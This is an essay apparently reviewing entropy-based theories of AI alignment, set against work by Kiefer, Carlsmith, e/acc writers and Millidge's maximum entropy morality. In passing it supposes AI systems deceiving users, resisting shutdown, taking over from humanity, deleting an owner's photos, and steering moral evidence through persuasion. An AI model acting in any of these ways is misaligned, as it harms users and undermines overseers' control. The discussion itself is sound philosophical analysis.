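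The proposal is in tension with Kiefer's own view, stated in the deep alignment paper, that simulated agents have no motives of their own. That view would seem to rule out their caring about anyone. The proposal's framework is ordinary reinforcement learning, and its suggested experiments can all run on a digital computer. They simulate bodily damage by hiding parts of an agent's observations, weakening its motors or adding noise to its decision-making. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention thermodynamic computing as a promising way to handle uncertainty but do not require it, and they describe existing simulated agents as showing "intrinsically-driven prosociality".

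One could reconcile the two papers by treating the simulations as models of care rather than cases of it. The experiments would then provide useful evidence about which arrangements produce caring behaviour, but not about motives.

### Do safe motives have to be human ones?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks AI systems can be safe without wanting what people want. In an essay responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he accepts that systems built with current methods may have strange motives, and that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme power could leave a world of almost no value to people. But he thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions safely, rather than systems that pursue long-term goals of their own in this way. He thinks the most important motives for following instructions safely are those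 that lead a system to reject "rogue" options, such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown.

Those motives apply to actions rather than distant outcomes, and they need not resemble human scruples as long as they keep working in the situations the system encounters. Carlsmith compares this to image recognition, where a program may classify pictures in an inhuman way, and misclassify trick images that would not fool a person, but still be reliable enough to use.

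Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have alien drives, and would want to move on from that situation quickly. Such a system might find a harmful plan that its scruples do not cover, and its strange motives make it harder to predict how it will behave in new circumstances.

Carlsmith's framework is useful for assessing entropy-driven agents. It covers how satisfied an AI is with its best harmless option, how averse it is to rogue actions in themselves, how averse it is to failing, and how much it values the power at stake. An occupancy agent seeks more options without limit and has no aversion to any kind of action. If a household robot of this type has four actions that leave it with equally varied futures, and one of them deletes its owner's photographs, it will delete them a quarter of the time. It gives some probability even to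 actions that would reduce its options, so a designer who wants it to reliably refuse an action has to remove that action altogether.

Kiefer takes the opposite view on how much motives matter, arguing that "superficial" alignment cannot be trusted and that genuine alignment requires entropic motivation. Kiefer thinks the most serious immediate threat to humanity would come from trusting systems that only appear to be coherent agents. AI systems with real motives might also be self-interested, but Kiefer considers that problem more manageable because people could try to instil values in them through design, culture and education, as they do with one another. Kiefer also denies, as part of a wider moral theory about entropy, that the essence of agency is a drive to preserve oneself at any cost.

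Kiefer concedes that entropic motivation is not enough. By this account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, so agreement about anything specific must depend on other things, such as a comparable scale of agency and a shared culture and learning history. Human motives don't guarantee safety either, since every dictator has had them.

Carlsmith and Kiefer agree that good behaviour in familiar situations may not carry over to new ones. Carlsmith hopes to address this by training and testing motives that reject dangerous actions, and notes that current systems' good behaviour already carries over fairly well to many new situations. Kiefer's demand for a different kind of motive is less persuasive because an agent that maximises the entropy of its actions is as unpredictable as its constraints allow. Trusting such an agent would therefore mean trusting its constraints.

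## Can values be derived from a tendency towards entropy?

Kiefer argues that entropy contributes to an entropy-driven agent's morals, even if the agent is only as trustworthy as its constraints. Kiefer grants that specific values are constraints, but holds that the capacity to value anything at all depends on what the constraints leave open. Kiefer also thinks that several great moral philosophers were describing this openness in other terms.

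### Kiefer's ethics

A woman who knows every fact about two job offers still has to decide which one she wants. In Kiefer's view, the facts come from outside her, but the valuing comes from her as a living agent. Kiefer suggests that an open-ended capacity to value requires some imprecision at the highest level of an agent's model of the world and itself, so that the agent has no fixed certainties about what will or should happen. Such an agent could question any of its values.

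Kiefer finds support in an argument that the British philosopher G. E. Moore made in 1903. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", then "pleasure is good" would only mean "pleasure is pleasant", which nobody who understood the words could doubt. But people can sensibly ask whether a particular pleasure, such as enjoying a rival's failure, is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore applied this "open question" test to every definition of goodness in non-moral terms, and concluded that goodness is simple and cannot be analysed. Kiefer adds that entropy measures what a description of the facts leaves open, and is therefore a good candidate for the source of value.

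Kiefer draws on Aristotle and Kant for an account of good conduct. Aristotle held that each virtue of character lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. Kiefer takes this to mean that no single passion dominates a virtuous person. Kant held that people act morally when they act on a principle that any rational agent could adopt, rather than from inclination. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only to keep his customers is acting from inclination. Kiefer interprets both ideals as a local equilibrium, the state of highest entropy that an agent's constraints allow, in which passing feelings no longer determine what the agent does. Kiefer argues that the tendency towards entropy is not just another inclination, because it doesn't aim at any specific outcome.

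This leads Kiefer to an ethics of letting go. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that a single blind will to live drove all striving, and that ethical conduct began when this will turned against itself. Kiefer keeps the single will but thinks it strives for free movement, which entropy measures. In his view, giving up attachment to one's own form therefore liberates the will to live, while clinging to a local structure at all costs is characteristic of cancer.

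### Two meanings of "open"

Entropy measures uncertainty about the facts. Moore's question is open in a different sense, because the concept of goodness does not settle it however much we know. If we knew everything about a lie that a man told to spare his friend's feelings, the entropy of our description would be zero, but we could still ask whether he was right to tell it. Conversely, a coin toss is uncertain but usually raises no moral question.

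Moore's test also applies to entropy, since we can ask whether a given change that raises entropy is good. Kiefer does not define goodness as entropy and so avoids the mistake Moore attacked. But the test then gives entropy no more support as the basis of value than it gives anything else.

Philosophers still disagree about the test. Critics point out that people had the concept of water long before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so goodness might also turn out to be a natural property even though the question seems open. One reply is that "water" means whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which chemistry can then identify, but the meaning of "good" leaves nothing similar for science to discover. If the critics are right, goodness could in principle be identical to entropy, but someone would still have to find evidence that it is.

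A different explanation of the open question would suit Kiefer better. Some later philosophers, following David Hume, held that judging something good involves being moved to pursue it, which a purely factual description cannot capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Moore did not explain the argument this way. This explanation is close to Kiefer's view that motives, not knowledge, start action. It would connect value to motivation, but Kiefer would still need to show that motivation comes from entropy.

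### Virtue and autonomy

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* gives Kiefer some support, since it describes virtuous action as coming from a "stable equilibrium of the soul". But this equilibrium need not be calm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Ethics*, the mean is the response that fits the situation, which is sometimes great anger. Six pounds of food is not necessarily right for an athlete just because ten is too much and two is too little. Reason has to find the right amount in each case. Aristotle also thought some acts, such as murder and theft, were always wrong. The Stoics, who held that anger and fear are never appropriate, seem closer to the detachment Kiefer admires.

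Virtue can also require very little entropy. Suppose a brave woman with a rope sees a stranger drowning. She throws the rope 98% of the time, shouts for help 1% of the time and walks away 1% of the time. Her choice has an entropy of 0.16 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for someone who picks among the three options at random. Kiefer could reply that she has the highest entropy her character allows. But a callous man who walks away 98% of the time may also have the highest entropy *his* character allows, so the difference between them lies in their constraints.

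Kant is harder still to fit into this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* reports that he rejected what he took to be Aristotle's doctrine of the mean. For Kant, a miser and a spendthrift differ in their principles, not just in how tightly they hold on to money, since the miser acquires wealth only to possess it and the spendthrift only to enjoy it. Kant also thought of virtue as the strength to do one's duty despite temptation, which differs from a state in which temptation has lost its force.

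For Kant, an autonomous will is also more than free from inclination, because it makes the law that binds it. If it takes its law from anything other than its own capacity to legislate for everyone, the result is what Kant calls heteronomy, or rule by something else. A law taken from thermodynamics seems to be a clear case of heteronomy.

Kant's ethics leaves some room for variety. The duty not to steal rules out specific acts, but the duty to help others does not specify whom to help or how much. A generous person might spread her help widely while keeping to both duties. Entropy could measure how much choice the duty to help leaves her, but it could not explain why she has that duty.

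### From what happens to what ought to happen

Kiefer presents entropy maximisation both as a description of how living things behave and as an ideal. Moore criticised a similar step from description to ideal in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He rejected the idea, which he thought had influenced the philosopher Herbert Spencer, that people should move in the direction of evolution simply because it is the direction of evolution. Moore argued that natural selection explains why some organisms survive, but that surviving does not make them better. He added that if the Earth gradually cooled, the same laws might cause human beings to die out while a species we consider far lower survived.

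Moore accepted that evolution might have brought progress, but pointed out that we would need an independent judgement about what is better to know this. He also allowed that knowledge of evolution could help us see which goals are achievable. Similarly, an engineer can use thermodynamics to calculate how much work a litre of fuel can do, but not to decide whether to put the fuel in an ambulance or a tank.

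The second law of thermodynamics is an even less helpful guide to values than evolution, because nobody can break it. Every action increases the world's total entropy, whether it is a surgeon's or a murderer's, so a duty to increase entropy gives no reason to choose one action over another.

Kiefer might instead appeal to the Buddhist, Stoic and Kantian thinkers who all describe conduct free from particular attachments. Agreement between such different traditions is some evidence that this freedom is worth having. But these thinkers' reasons for valuing it do not depend on thermodynamics.

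### Life or the final equilibrium

Kiefer says that if conventional cosmology is right, the tendency to overcome constraints will reach its "consummation" in thermodynamic equilibrium at the largest scale. No organism could live at equilibrium, because there would be no differences in temperature or concentration to sustain it. Since Kiefer counts movement as life, and molecules at equilibrium still move, life in this broad sense might continue. But every body and mind would have disappeared along with the other constraints, so nobody would be left to value anything.

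One could reply that the process matters, not its end. But suppose a store of food holds 300 megajoules of usable energy, in surroundings at 300 kelvin. Burning the food in an hour adds about a million joules per kelvin of entropy. If a woman lives on it instead, giving off heat at 100 watts, she adds the same amount over about five weeks. Someone who cared only about the final entropy would be indifferent between the two, and someone who wanted entropy to rise quickly would burn the food. Someone who prefers the five weeks of life must value the woman's life for some other reason.

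The variety of her possible actions might provide that reason, but this variety is path entropy, which the second law does not require to increase. An argument from path entropy therefore could not rely on a universal physical tendency.

Heylighen, by contrast, derives value from the need of living systems to maintain themselves against dissipation. This account favours life over equilibrium, but Moore's question also applies to it as a basis for ethics. Even if a taste for revenge helped our ancestors to survive, we can still ask whether revenge is good.

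### What the plankton admission costs

Kiefer does not think the deep alignment of plankton with humans refutes the account, but says little in the paper about the further conditions needed for agreement on concrete values.

Those conditions are most of what people want from alignment. Suppose parents are choosing a babysitter from ten applicants. All ten are deeply aligned with them in Kiefer's sense, including one who would leave the baby alone and go to a party, so knowing that an applicant is deeply aligned doesn't help the parents choose. At best, they could use the notion to distinguish living candidates from digital ones, but they still wouldn't know which of them would look after the baby.

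Kiefer proposes a richer ideal, in which an agent can reflect, has many actions open to it, understands what they mean, and feels no deep compulsion towards any of them. This excludes plankton. But it's not clear that lacking compulsions makes an agent safer, since a nurse's strong compulsion not to hurt her patients protects them.

### A different politics from similar physics

Effective accelerationists, who want technology and especially AI to advance faster, also appeal to the universe's tendency to produce entropy. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter driven by an energy source can reorganise itself to absorb and dissipate more energy. They infer that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.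 They see life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of doing this. The movement therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process.

Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* notes that his company is Extropic, which develops thermodynamic chips. Yet Verdon and Kiefer draw nearly opposite conclusions. Kiefer thinks it would be an unmitigated disaster if AI systems that cannot feel or value anything took over from humanity. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* declares no particular allegiance to biological life. It also dismisses the worry about "zombie" intelligences, arguing that conscious ones would have a thermodynamic or evolutionary advantage.

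The physical inference is doubtful. In its basic form, the theorem behind it compares a process with its own reverse:

probability of the process / probability of its reverse = exp(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces 10k of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. But it may be much rarer than a different process that produces only 2k. A forest fire, for example, is harder to undo than the fall of a leaf, but it is no more common. So the theorem does not imply that matter generally moves towards whatever produces the most entropy.

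Even if the inference were sound, it would not justify the politics. A reader of the notes raised an objection similar to Moore's, asking what we would think of a doctor who declined to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe was for her nutrients to return to the soil.

Jezos and bayeslord also have an argument for free markets that does not depend on the will of the universe. They say that central planners lack the information to control a complex society, and that regulation suppresses the variety a society needs to adapt. Economists can test these claims against evidence. But the claims are about means, and people would still have to decide what they wanted society to adapt for.

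### Entropy over moral views

In August 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a different use of the mathematics, called maximum entropy morality. Here, entropy is a property of a distribution over moral views, and it measures how unsure an AI system should be about which view is right. Millidge denies that entropy is good in itself.

Millidge wants to avoid aligning AI to either obedience or a fixed conception of the good. An obedient AI would give enormous power to the person or institution it obeyed, and one with a fixed conception would preserve any mistakes its makers had built into it. Millidge would instead have the AI protect the conditions under which people can keep working out what is good, and change its moral views only as much as new evidence requires.

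The rule for changing the AI's probabilities for the moral views extends Jaynes's principle. The current probabilities serve as the reference distribution. When a new constraint arrives, the AI picks the probabilities that satisfy it and have the smallest KL divergence from the reference distribution. Developers use the same measure to keep a language model close to its reference model. If the reference distribution gives every view the same probability, minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising entropy.

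For example, an AI might consider three views about how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a person's: not at all (a weight of 0), half as much (0.5) or equally (1). It gives these views probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, so the average weight is 0.35. New studies of animal pain then persuade people that the average should be 0.5.

In the solution, each step up in weight multiplies a view's probability by the same factor x, so the new probabilities are in the ratio

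0.5 : 0.3x : 0.2x²

The average is 0.5 only if the first and last views are equally likely, so 0.2x² = 0.5. This makes x about 1.58 and the probabilities 33.9%, 32.2% and 33.9%, a divergence of 0.07 nats from the old probabilities. The AI could also have satisfied the constraint by becoming certain of the middle view, but the divergence would have been 1.20 nats, and the AI would have discarded two views that the studies had not refuted.

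The AI must then decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose a farming policy would benefit people by 10 units and harm animals by 16. The policy scores +10, +2 and −6 under the three views, and the average after the update is +2. An AI that went by the average would approve the policy, even though it is seriously wrong under a view with a third of the probability. Millidge therefore considers extra protections, such as giving minority views a limited number of vetoes, since unlimited vetoes could block every decision.

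### What stays fixed

Other constraints on Millidge's provisional list protect the process itself. They would stop the AI from irreversibly closing off moral possibilities, dominating people, or manipulating their moral thinking. They would also leave people room to live by values the AI disagrees with, and guarantee basic rights and welfare to every being that now counts morally. People could inspect the record of each moral update and reverse any update that proved mistaken. While society stayed within these limits, the AI would mostly leave it alone, as a thermostat does nothing when a room is at the right temperature.

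Millidge compares this to flying a rocket to Mars. Nobody could aim well enough at launch to get there without steering, but a crew that can measure and correct its errors does not need perfect aim. Millidge acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because the crew knows where Mars is, whereas nobody knows where moral progress leads.

Specifying values in more detail in advance makes people more likely to lock in a mistake, but leaving more open lets the AI's values drift further, through small and apparently justified steps, potentially to something people today would find appalling. Millidge hopes to fix only the minimum that prevents disaster, and admits that this may lose something vital.

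### Who chooses?

The outcome of an update depends on where it starts. The table applies the same constraint, an average weight of 0.5, to three reference distributions:

| Starting probabilities for weights 0, 0.5 and 1 | Probabilities after the update |
| --- | --- |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 33.9%, 32.2%, 33.9% |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 36.4%, 27.3%, 36.4% |
| 60%, 40%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |

In the last row, whoever set up the AI had ruled out the view that animals matter equally. The AI can then reach the required average only by becoming certain of the middle view, even though the evidence should have made it less confident. No later evidence can raise the probability of a view from zero. If people in 1800 had built such a system and left out the view that women should vote, the system could never have come to accept that view.

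The constraint matters just as much. If people decided that the average weight should be 0.6, the view that animals matter equally would rise to 44% in the first row. A study of pain in fish reports facts, but the weight is a moral judgement, so someone has to judge that the study supports 0.6 and not 0.5. Millidge leaves open what counts as moral evidence, and worries that a powerful AI might select the evidence to steer the result. The proposed safeguards include independent checks and records of where each piece of evidence came from, but Millidge has no specific solution for an AI that is very good at persuasion.

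Millidge acknowledges that the protected constraints are not neutral, joking that "Sovereign is he who decides the constraint", but hopes that people with very different values could accept a short list. Some items would still be controversial. For example, a guarantee for every being that now counts morally requires deciding whether embryos and chickens count, and the staff of an AI company might well be the first to decide. That is uncomfortably close to the concentration of power Millidge set out to avoid, although people could at least see the choice and contest it.

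I think this is a better use of entropy in ethics than Kiefer's, because the values do not come from entropy. People first decide what counts as a moral reason, and the rule then determines how far an AI should change its mind. The rule would work the same way on a digital chip.
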